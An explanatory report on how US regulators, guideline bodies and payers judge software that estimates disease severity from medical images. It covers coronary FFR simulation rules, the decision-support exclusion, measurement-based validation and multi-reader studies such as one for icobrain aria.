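# What regulators and guideline bodies ask of software that estimates disease severity from medical images

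## How software grades disease from images, and who sets the conditions for its use

Severity software takes a medical image, such as a scan, a photograph or a microscope slide, and outputs a number or grade for how advanced a disease is. Doctors use the output to decide who needs another test, a drug or an operation, and who can safely wait, so a wrong value can lead to harm. Regulators in the United States and Europe treat such software as a medical device, and its maker must produce evidence before selling it. There is less agreement on what that evidence should be. Regulators, medical societies and the bodies that pay for care set different requirements for the same product, and researchers disagree about what to compare the software with.

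### A narrowed artery and a ratio of 0.78

A patient who gets chest pain on the stairs might have a computed tomography (CT) scan that shows a narrowing in one of the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle with blood. A radiologist can see roughly how tight the narrowing is. It is harder to tell whether the narrowing deprives the muscle beyond it of the blood it needs, because that also depends on the narrowing's length, how much muscle the artery feeds and the state of the small vessels downstream.

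Fractional flow reserve (FFR) is the usual way to find out. A cardiologist passes a thin wire with a pressure sensor through a catheter into the artery, gives a drug that opens the small vessels as wide as they will go, and divides one pressure by another:

FFR = P_d / P_a

P_a is the mean pressure before the narrowing, and P_d is the mean pressure beyond it. If P_a is 100 millimetres of mercury and P_d is 78, the FFR is 0.78, which means the narrowing has cut the maximum blood flow to that part of the heart by about 22%. A healthy artery gives a value close to 1.

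Severity software for this disease, such as HeartFlow's FFRct, estimates the same ratio without the wire. According to FFRct's intended-use statement, in a copy of the regulator's record kept by the consultancy Innolitics, the software builds a three-dimensional model of the arteries from still CT images, simulates pressure, velocity and flow, and computes the ratio from these. The statement covers clinically stable patients with symptoms and coronary artery disease, which excludes anyone having a heart attack. Because a CT scan doesn't measure pressure, the 0.78 on the screen is calculated from anatomy and assumptions about flow, and a doctor cannot tell from the number alone how close it is to what the wire would have measured.

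Cardiologists usually treat a fractional flow reserve (FFR) of 0.80 or below as significant, meaning that the narrowing probably deprives the heart muscle of blood under exertion. A patient at 0.78 will probably go on to a catheter examination, where the cardiologist may check the value with a wire and may open the artery with a stent, a small mesh tube. At 0.83 the same patient would more likely go home with tablets and a follow-up appointment. Nothing in the heart changes abruptly at 0.80. Early studies used 0.75, and many cardiologists still regard values between 0.75 and 0.80 as a grey zone. An error of 0.05 in the software's estimate could therefore change the treatment of a patient at 0.78, but not of one at 0.55.

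### Numbers and grades

FFR is a continuous output, so it can take any value in its range. It corresponds to a measurand, the physical quantity a measurement is supposed to capture, which in this case is the ratio of two pressures in a particular artery. Much other severity software outputs an ordinal grade, which is one of a set of ranked categories that are not equally spaced.

Software that examines retinal photographs of people with diabetes commonly uses five grades, from no visible disease through mild, moderate and severe damage to the proliferative stage, in which fragile new vessels grow and may bleed, endangering the patient's sight. A few tiny bulges in the vessel walls are enough for a grade of mild. For knee X-rays, the common scale is Kellgren–Lawrence, which grades bony spurs and the loss of space between the bones from 0 to 4. Grade 1 means "doubtful" change, so it reflects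 the uncertainty of the person reading the X-ray as much as the state of the knee. Pathologists stage scarring in a liver sample by where the scars lie and whether they join up, so stage 4 (cirrhosis) does not mean twice as much scar as stage 2.

Ordinary arithmetic, such as averaging, can mislead on such scales. If software grades a stage 1 liver as stage 2 and a stage 4 liver as stage 3, its average error is zero, even though it has missed the second patient's cirrhosis.

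The kind of output also limits the choice of reference standard, which is the best available method of establishing a patient's true condition. Testers compare the software's results against this standard. FFR can be measured with a pressure wire, but a knee grade can usually be checked only against the opinion of experienced readers, who do not always agree with one another or with their own grades from a month earlier. The distinction between continuous numbers and grades is not always clear, since a cardiologist who applies the 0.80 line turns a continuous number into a two-step grade.

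### Who decides what

Before the 0.78 can influence anyone's care, several bodies have had their say, and they were not answering the same question.

A regulator decides whether a company may sell the software. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Guideline bodies such as the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association, rather than FDA, advise cardiologists on whether to use it. Their committees weigh the published studies and recommend tests for particular kinds of patients. In England the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a health-technology assessor, judges whether a product is worth its cost to the health service compared with what doctors do already. In the United States, Medicare and private insurers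 each decide whether to cover a product.

Journal checklists cover only how researchers report their studies. Editors ask researchers to follow them so that a paper on diagnostic accuracy, for example, states how the researchers chose the patients and what the reference standard was. A study can satisfy every item and still show that the software is useless. But the other bodies depend on what researchers report, so information missing from the papers is also missing from the evidence those bodies use.

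These decisions often differ. A product can be on sale without any guideline recommending it, or be recommended in one country but not funded in another.

### Which US documents bind

US requirements for severity software lie scattered over documents of very different legal force, and commentary on them often runs the documents together.

The highest-ranking rules are in a statute, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which binds both companies and FDA. Under the Act, FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. General controls, such as rules on labelling and manufacturing quality, apply to all three. For a medium-risk (class II) device, FDA can add special controls, which are legally binding requirements written for one type of device. FDA's classification orders for these devices rest on the finding that general and special controls together give reasonable assurance of safety and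 effectiveness.

FDA usually creates special controls through the De Novo route, which is for a new type of low- or medium-risk device with nothing comparable on the market. FDA examines the first product, creates a device type for it and writes the special controls. Later makers can use the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Software that simulates coronary blood flow took the De Novo route, and at a maker's request FDA put the new type in class II on 26 November 2014. FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Coronary Vascular Physiologic Simulation Software* wrote that decision into the Code of Federal Regulations and requires every later 510(k) applicant to comply with the special controls. The clearances listed in RegDataLab's *PJA — Coronary Vascular Physiologic Simulation Software Class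 II* include a competitor's product, DEEPVESSEL FFR, in April 2022 and a new version of HeartFlow's in July 2025.

The first product of its type to be authorized thus determines much of the evidence required of later ones. Innolitics describes two De Novo decisions from 2026 with the same effect. One created a device type for software that helps classify Parkinsonian syndromes from MRI scans, and the other created one for software that predicts whether a burn will heal.

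The coronary rule, published in the online Code as the eCFR's *Coronary vascular physiologic simulation software device*, is binding and covers prescription software whose results go to a qualified clinician for review. A second binding rule covers machine-learning software that takes measurements from radiology images and comes with a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan, authorised in advance, lets the maker alter the software in stated ways without a new application. FDA settled this classification with the first applicant on 24 February 2023, but the public order, the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), did not take effect until 17 June 2026.

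FDA guidance has less legal force than statutes and regulations. It sets out the agency's current thinking, and the word "should" marks a recommendation. A company may take another approach that satisfies the statute and the regulations, but it has to persuade FDA's reviewers that it does. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the main guidance on where device regulation begins for this kind of software, and it is final but not binding.

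Draft guidance carries even less weight than final guidance, because FDA has not yet adopted it even as a recommendation. The document most useful to makers of AI-based severity software is still a draft. FDA published this guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. According to FDA's notice, it will, once finalized, recommend what to include in a marketing submission and how to manage such a device over its whole life. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that FDA had put the final version among its top priorities for the coming twelve months. The draft is not a requirement, but a company would be unwise to ignore it.

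### Why the decision-support exclusion does not help

One part of the statute looks at first as if it might free severity software from all of this. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took certain software for clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a device. The thought behind the exclusion is easy to follow: if a program only sets out information and options that a doctor can check, the doctor remains the safeguard. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

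1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
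4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

The coronary software fails the first criterion because it analyses a CT scan. FDA counts taking a measurement from an image as analysis, along with working out the size or shape of a suspected nodule. Medical images include pathology and skin images as well as CT, X-ray, ultrasound and MRI. Pictures taken for non-medical purposes also count if software analyses them for a medical purpose. The retinal, knee and liver products fail the criterion for the same reason.

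In two of the guidance's worked examples, FDA classes image-analysis software as a device. One program computes or approximates FFR from CT images, and the other highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses how severe the disease is. Both also fail the second criterion, because FDA does not regard analysing an image as analysing medical information, and the third, because they give a specific diagnostic output rather than a recommendation for the doctor to weigh.

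Explaining the calculation more fully would not stop FDA from treating the software as a device. FDA does not say that either example fails the fourth criterion, and under the guidance's convention readers can assume that a product meets any criterion FDA leaves unmentioned. Failing any one criterion is enough for the software to be treated as a device. A more tentative output would not help either, since FDA also treats as a device any software that derives a ranked list of possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image.

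A radiologist's written report is medical information, as FDA uses the term. A separate program that matches the report's findings to a treatment guideline may therefore fall outside device regulation, if it meets the remaining criteria.

Under the January 2026 guidance, FDA still holds that software with a single specific recommendation fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The law firm Covington judged that the revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and for imaging that is clearly right. In FDA's own example, a program that summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis benefits from the new leniency, but not if it also analyses the image to generate the findings or make measurements. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer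 Institute, interviewed in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, also expected little effect on traditional radiology software, because "any device that analyzes images directly" remains a regulated device.

The words "medical image" are in the statute, so FDA could not remove this obstacle by rewriting its guidance. Critics of the previous version, from 2022, had complained that FDA was adding conditions that Congress never wrote, but that complaint does not apply to this condition.

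FDA issued the 2026 guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January, so readers may come across either version. FDA's web page for the document lists only "January 2026" and the status "Final", without mentioning the replacement. However, the cover of the current text is marked as superseding the earlier one, and Faruq and Deoras (2026) gave both dates in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA webinar of 11 March. FDA had moved its concern about urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, and the replacement made a small correction, deleting a leftover reference on two pages. FDA's *Step 6*, part of an online questionnaire for software makers, still has the old wording, which counts urgency under the third criterion. None of this changes the answer for severity software, because the questionnaire's first question is also whether the software analyses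 a medical image.

### Four views of the evidence owed

Severity software is a device, and its maker must provide some evidence before selling it. Some people treat severity as a measurement, and think the maker should compare the software's values with the physical quantity itself and report the error across the whole range, much as the US special controls for coronary software require. Others treat severity as an expert judgement, and think the maker should show that the software agrees with skilled readers or helps ordinary ones read better. Many guideline committees and payers also want evidence that patients fare better when their doctors use the software, or at least do as well with fewer invasive procedures. Some developers argue that more of the evidence should come from routine use after the software is on the market. In an October 2025 petition, described in AuntMinnie's *Petition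 to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, petitioners asked FDA for a different route to market on the ground that American hospitals have fallen behind European ones in the software they can use.

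## The view that severity is a measurement: the US rules

People who treat severity as a measurement want the makers of severity software to work the way hospital laboratories do. When a laboratory reports a patient's blood potassium, it gives a number with a unit, and its staff know roughly how much the number would change if they ran the sample again, because they regularly test control samples with a known potassium content. Carey reports in *Advancing precision medicine through quantitative imaging* that leaders of the Quantitative Medical Imaging Coalition, a nonprofit launched in November 2025, want to adapt laboratories' quality-control standards to measurements from images.

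The case for this is strongest where treatment depends on a small difference, as it does for the patient with an FFR of 0.78. If the software's values are typically within 0.01 of the wire's, that patient is very probably below the treatment threshold, but if they typically differ by 0.10, the patient could easily be on either side.

The same problem arises when doctors follow a patient over time. Suppose software estimates a patient's ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber expels with each beat, at 59% in March and 54% in September. The heart may have weakened, or the software may have given different results for an unchanged heart. A doctor can judge which is more likely only if the maker has established how much the result varies when the heart hasn't changed. A finding that the software agrees with experts in nine cases out of ten doesn't provide that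 information.

In *ESR Statement on the Validation of Imaging Biomarkers*, the European Society of Radiology calls metrology, the science of measurement, the right field for validating measurements taken from images, "as for any other measurement devices". *Metrology for MRI* argues from history that measurements are rarely consistent until someone has carefully analysed their errors and tied the measurements to a common reference, and that this applies to MRI scanners too.

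Much of the American work came from the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), a project of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). A successor committee was to take over QIBA's governance in December 2023, according to RSNA's *QIBA Transition To QUIC* (2023). *DCE-MRI, DW-MRI, and MRS in Cancer* reports that QIBA recommended that researchers evaluate a measurement's uncertainty before anyone uses the measurement to judge a treatment, predict a patient's course or characterise a lesion.

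### FDA's guidance on measurements from images

FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022) builds on QIBA's definitions. The guidance is final but not binding, and it covers any radiological device that produces numerical values from images.

A few of its terms recur in the binding rules. Bias is the systematic difference between the software's values and the true ones. Precision is how closely repeated measurements match one another. Repeatability is precision under the same conditions over a short time, and reproducibility is precision under changed conditions, such as another scanner, hospital or operator. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has excellent repeatability and a bias of two kilograms.

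FDA asks makers to look for errors that come from the patient, from taking the image and from processing it. FDA's summary of its 2014 decision on HeartFlow's coronary software, reprinted in Innolitics' *HEARTFLOW FFRCT*, lists limitations of each kind. Heavy calcium deposits in a patient's arteries may make the software less reliable at recognizing healthy ones. The result may also suffer if the hospital scans the patient without first giving nitrates, which widen the coronary arteries, or if movement blurs the image. During processing, HeartFlow's analysts sometimes have to make assumptions where the scan leaves the anatomy unclear, and these can change the result too. FDA suggests that makers find out which sources matter most through a sensitivity analysis, in which they vary one factor at a time and observe how much the output changes.

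FDA then recommends ten steps for the assessment:

1. Define what the software measures, how its output relates to the measurand, and the conditions of use.
2. Choose a reference standard and the aspects of performance to test, such as bias and precision.
3. Characterise performance under the conditions stated on the label.
4. Define the unit of the experiment, for example each lesion or each patient.
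5. Choose the statistics, for example limits of agreement, the range within which about 95% of the differences between software and reference standard fall.
6. Set acceptance criteria that suit the intended use.
7. Specify the study design, the data it needs and the analysis plan.
8. Collect the data.
9. Analyse them.
10. Compare the results with the acceptance criteria.

The order of the steps provides much of the protection, because a maker who sets the acceptance criteria at step 6 cannot change them after seeing the results at step 9. The first step also limits the testing. If the software accepts only images with pixels smaller than 1 millimetre, FDA does not expect the maker to test it on coarser images.

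Step 4 can change the headline figure. HeartFlow's main study covered 484 arteries in 254 patients. The software's specificity was 85.8% when counted by artery, meaning that it correctly cleared that share of the arteries without a significant narrowing. Specificity fell to 78.7% when counted by patient, because a single false alarm in any artery is enough to misclassify a patient.

In FDA's example of a complete specification, a tool that measures lesions on MRI scans has a bias below 10% for lesions of 3 to 20 millimetres, tested against widely accepted phantoms. A phantom is a physical or digital object whose dimensions the tester already knows, whereas the true size of a lesion in a living patient is often unknown. But phantoms are simpler than patients, so software that does well on them may do worse in a clinic.

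The 10% is only an example. FDA does not set a maximum error, because the devices and their uses differ too much for one limit. Each maker proposes its own criteria and has to defend them to FDA's reviewers.

### Error across the whole range

FDA wants every maker of such software to state the uncertainty of its measurements, meaning the spread of values that could reasonably be the true one. Makers should give this uncertainty in the units of the quantity being measured where possible. They should also cover the whole operating range, because a tool that works well on large structures may do badly on small ones.

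HeartFlow's report to doctors already did something close to this in 2014. It came with a table of the average difference between the software and the pressure wire in the company's main study, split by the software's own result. Innolitics reproduces the figures:

| FFR according to the software | Average difference from the wire | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or below | −0.05 | 0.11 |
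| 0.70 to 0.75 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.76 to 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.81 to 0.84 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.91 to 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| All results | −0.03 | 0.07 |

The minus signs mean that the software read lower than the wire, which makes a narrowing look worse than it is. The standard deviation measures how widely the individual differences varied around their average. It is almost three times as large in the most diseased arteries as in the nearly normal ones, so the overall figure of 0.07 understates the variation in the patients doctors are most likely to treat.

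For the patient at 0.78, the table implies an average wire reading of about 0.81, which is on the other side of the treatment threshold. If the differences follow a bell curve, roughly a third of such patients would have a wire reading below 0.73 or above 0.89. The label warns that these figures come from one study population and may not hold for others. Even so, a doctor can see from the table that 0.78 is a borderline result.

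Some of the scatter comes from the software's own inconsistency. Supporting documents published by NICE cite one study, at the time the only published data on the question, in which repeating the whole process gave limits of agreement of −0.06 to 0.08. The documents describe this as equivalent to the reproducibility of the pressure wire. Because the wire's readings also vary when repeated, some of the difference between software and wire comes from the wire.

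FDA would prefer makers to show the uncertainty on the screen beside the result, as Caption Health's heart ultrasound software does. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* gives a sample display: an ejection fraction of "59%", a predicted error of "±6%" that depends on image quality, the category "Normal", and an 80% likelihood that this category is right. Caption Health also tested whether the predicted error matched the actual error.

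A stated uncertainty is still likely to be too small. FDA notes that tests under controlled conditions will probably show less uncertainty than doctors encounter in practice.

To help users interpret the number, FDA also recommends that the label state the quantity the software measures and its units, any restrictions on the images, and the training that users need. If accuracy depends on the user checking the images first, the label should explain how to check them and what to do when an image fails. Software that compares a patient with a reference database should come with a description of the people in that database, including the number in each category.

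### Why automation raises the burden

FDA illustrates this with manual, semi-automated and fully automated versions of a hypothetical tool for measuring stenosis, the narrowing of a blood vessel.

With the manual tool, the user measures the vessel on the image and the software applies a geometric formula. Because the user can see every step, FDA asks mainly for proof that the software does the geometry correctly. The maker can show this by running the software on simple digital shapes of known size. The maker need not promise any particular accuracy, because accuracy depends so much on the person measuring. But FDA wants the label to tell users clearly that nobody knows how well the tool performs in any specific clinical use.

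A semi-automated tool performs some steps that even an expert cannot follow, and the user then inspects and corrects the result. An expert will notice if the software has outlined the wrong vessel, but probably not if it makes every vessel 4% too narrow. FDA therefore recommends a fuller evaluation, on phantoms, clinical images or both. The maker should test the tool as people will use it, including their corrections, and should also measure how well the automated steps perform, because skilled users' corrections could otherwise hide the software's mistakes.

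The fully automated tool may leave nobody able to catch even gross errors. FDA recommends setting performance limits in advance and testing on clinical images that cover the expected variety of patients and scanners, including cases where the algorithm is likely to fail. Phantoms can help but probably cannot replace clinical images. The maker should also help users recognise situations in which the output is wrong but doesn't look wrong.

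Software varies less than people do, which a maker might want to advertise. FDA asks for evidence from a comparison with expert users before a maker claims that an automated tool is more accurate and reproducible than manual measurement. It also warns that better reproducibility may not bring better accuracy. For example, software that measures every vessel as 4% too narrow is reproducible but inaccurate.

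HeartFlow's product does not fit neatly into this scheme. In the version that FDA authorised in 2014, company analysts helped build the model of the arteries, so people reviewed the intermediate steps. But the doctor who acts on the result receives a finished report from outside the hospital. For that doctor, the product is close to a fully automated tool, and the reasons for demanding more evidence apply.

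### The coronary rule

The binding rule for coronary simulation software is seven years older than the guidance and requires much of the same evidence. FDA wrote it to address four risks: a false negative that delays treatment, a false positive that leads to the wrong treatment, a report that arrives late, and a doctor who misreads the result.

Under the text in the eCFR, a maker must first show in non-clinical tests that its computational model of blood flow is valid. HeartFlow relied on laboratory experiments that compared the computed flow with flow measured by laser and MRI in a physical model. The maker must then supply clinical data comparing the output with "a clinically acceptable method". HeartFlow used the pressure wire, though the rule does not name it. Across the full range of values, the maker must assess agreement and report both sensitivity (the share of significant narrowings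 that the software finds) and specificity.

Several other provisions rule out study methods that make a product look better than it is. If the software uses a cutoff such as 0.80, the maker must set and justify it before the validation study. A company that tried every cutoff from 0.70 to 0.90 on the finished data and kept the best would report an accuracy that the next hospital could not reproduce.

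The maker must also state its image quality standards and the proportion of scans the software rejects. If the software rejects one scan in five, its accuracy has been tested only on the easier four, and a hospital needs to know how often it will get no result. When a study includes several arteries from the same patient, the analysis must not treat them as independent without good reason. Those arteries share a scan and a set of flow assumptions, so their errors tend to be correlated, and ignoring this makes the results look more certain than they are.

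The rule requires the maker to test repeatability and reproducibility with several qualified operators, who must follow its planned production procedure on images of the quality that hospitals are likely to send. The maker must state which factors it held constant and which it varied. HeartFlow tested the same analyst repeating a case and different analysts working on the same case, under conditions that included the worst acceptable images and minimally trained staff. FDA's summary at Innolitics describes the variation as acceptable but gives no figure. The rule also covers age, other illnesses and the part of the artery, and it requires the label to describe the measurement error across the expected range.

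The rule doesn't specify how good the agreement must be, and HeartFlow's own authorization shows how much latitude that leaves. The main test in its study was whether the software put arteries on the correct side of 0.80. Sensitivity was 83.5% and specificity was 85.8%. (FDA's summary swaps these two figures in its closing discussion.) The company had set its own targets of 65% for sensitivity and 55% for specificity. FDA had not agreed to these targets because the study took place outside the United States. The lower confidence bounds, 75.3% and 81.5%, were also well above the targets.

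The product did less well as a measurement. FDA's reviewers wrote that its values "were not found to be precisely correlated" with the wire's across the range. They still authorized it, and required the label to state the error.

There is a good argument for that decision. The rule also calls for a comparison with other available tests, in this case a doctor judging the narrowing from the CT scan alone. Counted by patient, the software's specificity was 78.7%, against 33.9% for the doctor's judgment, but it missed more of the patients with significant disease (its sensitivity was 86.3%, against 93.8%). An imprecise measurement can still be far better than what doctors had before. But it follows that the coronary rule, for all its detail, requires a maker to measure and disclose the software's error, but not to keep it small. The doctor who reads the label has to decide whether 0.78 is precise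 enough to act on.

### The machine-learning rule and the liver-iron rule

The rule for machine-learning software that took effect in June 2026 grew out of Caption Health's ejection-fraction software, according to the order in the Federal Register. The text, in the eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, requires "objective performance measures" and lists examples from which the maker can choose. Some apply to numbers, such as Bland–Altman plots, which show the difference between two methods for every case. Others apply to outlines drawn on an image, such as the Dice coefficient, which measures how much two outlines overlap.

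The 2026 rule's strictest requirements concern data. The maker must describe the training data, including how people annotated them, and must test the software on cases not used in training or development. The coronary rule requires neither. HeartFlow's product calculated flow from physical equations, whereas a machine-learning model can do very well on images it has seen and poorly on new ones. The 2026 rule also requires enough test cases from important subgroups, and a label that gives current performance with confidence intervals and describes when the software may fail.

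This rule is looser than the coronary rule on measurement, though. It does not explicitly require agreement across the full range, repeatability tests, a rejection rate or a cutoff fixed in advance. It applies only to software with a predetermined change control plan, so a competitor's software that makes the same measurement without one falls outside this device type. FDA had cleared an earlier version of Caption Health's product without a plan, and the company added one without any new performance testing.

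A third rule, FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Liver Iron Concentration Imaging Companion* (2025), covers software that calculates iron concentration in the liver from MRI scans. Doctors use the result to decide whether patients with a form of thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, need the drug deferasirox, and to monitor them while they take it. The maker must demonstrate the bias, precision, repeatability and reproducibility of the measurements in both clinical and non-clinical tests. The label must explain how to check the images and the processing, and must state sensitivity and specificity.

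The rule reflects the measurement view with very little added. That approach suits this software because iron concentration is a physical quantity and the software has one narrow purpose. FDA made the decision in January 2013 for a product called FerriScan but did not publish it as a regulation until August 2025.

### Where the measurement view runs out

This approach depends on having a reference to measure against. FDA acknowledges that nobody can evaluate bias without knowing the true value, and that a maker must then use an accepted value instead. The true value is often unknown. For many MRI measurements, researchers have no reference inside a living body and extrapolate from phantoms, as *DCE-MRI, DW-MRI, and MRS in Cancer* explains. *Rethinking MRI as a measurement device through modular and portable pipelines* denies that MRI scanners are true measurement systems, because their intended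 use lacks the rigour that metrology demands.

Expert cardiologists produced Caption Health's reference values by working out the ejection fraction from the same kind of ultrasound images. Across 186 patient studies, the software typically differed from the experts by 7.21 percentage points, within the limit of 9.2 set in advance. This figure is a distance from expert opinion, although it has the form of a measurement error, so the study could not have found a bias that the experts shared.

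A correct number may also be of no use to the patient. FDA's 2022 guidance does not cover clinical validation. In FDA's example of the stenosis tool, the guidance covers reporting how narrow a vessel is, but not linking that percentage to the chance of a cardiac event. For clinical validation, FDA referred makers to its December 2017 guidance, *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation*.

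FDA withdrew that document on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) and Fitzgerald's *FDA updates broaden wellness and clinical decision support software devices under enforcement* (2026). McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, saw the withdrawal as consistent with FDA's recent relaxation of digital health rules. In *FDA Asked the Question It Already Answered*, techinhsr objected that FDA had issued no press release, invited no comments and published no replacement.

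FDA does not seem to have planned a direct successor. Its device centre's work plan, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, lists none. The nearest items are the draft guidance on AI-enabled devices and a document on clinical data in 510(k) applications, which the plan describes as under construction. FDA's web page still marked the 2022 guidance as final in August 2026. That guidance explains to makers how to show that a number is accurate, but for showing that the number matters to patients, it refers them to a withdrawn document. The withdrawal does not affect the binding rules, and coronary software still needs clinical data.

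The largest gap in the FDA guidance is that it expressly excludes ordinal grades. It covers only values for which the difference between any two is meaningful. FDA's example of an excluded grade is BI-RADS, which radiologists use to score the suspicion of cancer in a breast image. The exclusion is sound, since the steps of such a scale are unequal. But it also leaves out the Kellgren–Lawrence grade of a knee, the stage of liver scarring and the five grades of diabetic eye disease, which can matter as much to a patient as a measured value such as a ratio of pressures.

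The error of some severity grades can be calculated from the measurement they are based on. Caption Health's software labels a heart "Normal" based on its ejection fraction, so it can calculate how likely the label is to be right. A Kellgren–Lawrence grade is not based on such a number, so it can only be checked against the opinions of people who read the images.

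## The view that severity is an expert judgement: reader studies and reporting checklists

People who treat severity as an expert judgement think software should match readers' grades, because a Kellgren–Lawrence grade can only be checked against readers' opinions. According to RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*, the grade helps to decide who is eligible for treatment and who can enter a clinical trial, and the people who wrote those criteria had readers' grades in mind. If software calls a knee grade 3 when skilled readers consistently call it grade 2, it is using a different scale rather than finding a truer grade.

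Most severity software advises a doctor who also looks at the image and makes the final decision, so the patient's treatment depends on the doctor's grade. The software's accuracy alone is a poor guide to that grade. Doctors may ignore excellent software, and they may benefit greatly from mediocre software if it catches small abnormalities they overlook and its false alarms are easy to dismiss. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) endorses the principle that makers should look at the performance of the "Human-AI team" and not just the model in isolation.

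### How a reader study works

The usual way to test doctor and software together is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several doctors read the same images with and without the software. FDA gives its most detailed advice on running one in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). That guidance formally covers only software that points out possible abnormalities, but makers of grading software have followed it too.

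The researchers first collect cases and obtain a reference grade for each, often from a panel of specialists who do not also serve as readers. They usually include a much higher proportion of diseased patients than a clinic would see, because a few hundred ordinary scans might contain only a handful of severe cases. They then recruit readers who resemble the product's future users, since results from six professors at one hospital would be weak evidence of how general radiologists perform.

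In a fully crossed study, every reader reads every case both ways, so 16 readers and 199 cases produce 6,368 readings. This design gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

FDA recommends a washout period of at least four weeks before the same reader sees a scan again, because a reader might remember a striking scan from the first session. The researchers should also randomise the order. If everyone read without the software first, practice alone might explain an improvement. When the software is meant to act as a second reader, the doctor can instead read the case alone and look at the output immediately afterwards. This avoids the wait, but it gives the doctor extra time with the case, and a doctor who expects help may be less thorough at first.

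Masking prevents one part of the study from biasing another. Under the 2025 draft, the readers should not know the reference grades, the specialists who set those grades should not see the software's output, and the developers should not see the test cases. If the specialists saw the output, their grades might shift towards it, and the study would overstate the software's accuracy.

A common endpoint is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC doesn't show how many patients a doctor would send for treatment, FDA also recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity, based on readers' explicit yes-or-no decisions.

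The analysis then has to allow for chance in the choice of readers as well as the choice of cases. For a simple average of the software's benefit over R readers and C cases, the uncertainty is roughly:

variance = V_readers / R + V_cases / C + V_other / (R × C)

V_readers is how much the benefit varies from reader to reader, V_cases is how much it varies from case to case, and V_other is the remaining variation. Adding cases shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. A study with four readers and 10,000 cases could measure very precisely how much the software helps those four people and still be a poor guide to how much it would help other readers.

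Even a well-run reader study is artificial. The readers know that no patient's care depends on their answers, and they may see disease more readily once they notice how many cases are abnormal.

### When FDA expects one

Standalone testing compares the software's output directly with the reference standard, without a doctor in between. It is cheaper than a reader study, and a maker can run it on thousands of images. It also reveals the software's own errors.

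In the 2025 draft, FDA bases the choice between standalone tests and reader studies on the software's role. The more independently the software works, the more weight standalone results may carry. For software that helps a doctor interpret medical images, reader studies "typically serve as the primary performance evaluation", and in some cases FDA would want both. If the software estimates a defined measurement that has an accepted reference method, the maker may need a precision study. The draft therefore also allows for the view that severity is a measurement, and makers of grading software have some scope to argue about which description fits their product.

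The requirement is binding for one type of product, software that characterises suspicious lesions. Under the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, the maker must show that the software improves readers' performance and must also supply standalone results. The rule does not apply to severity software in general.

Researchers who run only a standalone test can't claim that doctors will do better with the software. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* compared the output of software that grades prostate cancer in biopsies with the unaided consensus of 11 pathologists. The researchers acknowledged that they could not show that the software improved accuracy, speed or agreement, because no pathologist had used it.

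### A reader study of software that grades brain changes

Some antibody drugs for Alzheimer's disease can cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain, known as amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA). Doctors monitor patients with MRI scans and may suspend the drug, depending on how severe the changes are. One to four new microbleeds count as mild, five to nine as moderate and ten or more as severe. To apply these cutoffs, someone has to judge which dark specks on the scan are new bleeds.

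The Belgian company icometrix makes icobrain aria, which detects and grades these changes. The company used a reader study to win US clearance in November 2024, and FDA (2024) published the company's summary with the clearance letter. Sixteen American radiologists read scans from 199 patients in trials of the drug aducanumab, both with and without the software. The reference standard was the consensus of three experts. The primary endpoints were the changes in AUC for detecting swelling and bleeding, and all showed statistically significant improvement.

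The table gives the results for swelling and for superficial siderosis, which is a deposit of blood products on the surface of the brain.

| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling: AUC | 0.822 | 0.873 | 0.838 |
| Swelling: sensitivity | 70.9% | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| Swelling: specificity | 91.7% | 83.0% | 67.1% |
| Siderosis: AUC | 0.721 | 0.784 | 0.816 |
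| Siderosis: sensitivity | 49.7% | 59.9% | 66.7% |
| Siderosis: specificity | 92.7% | 95.6% | 95.0% |

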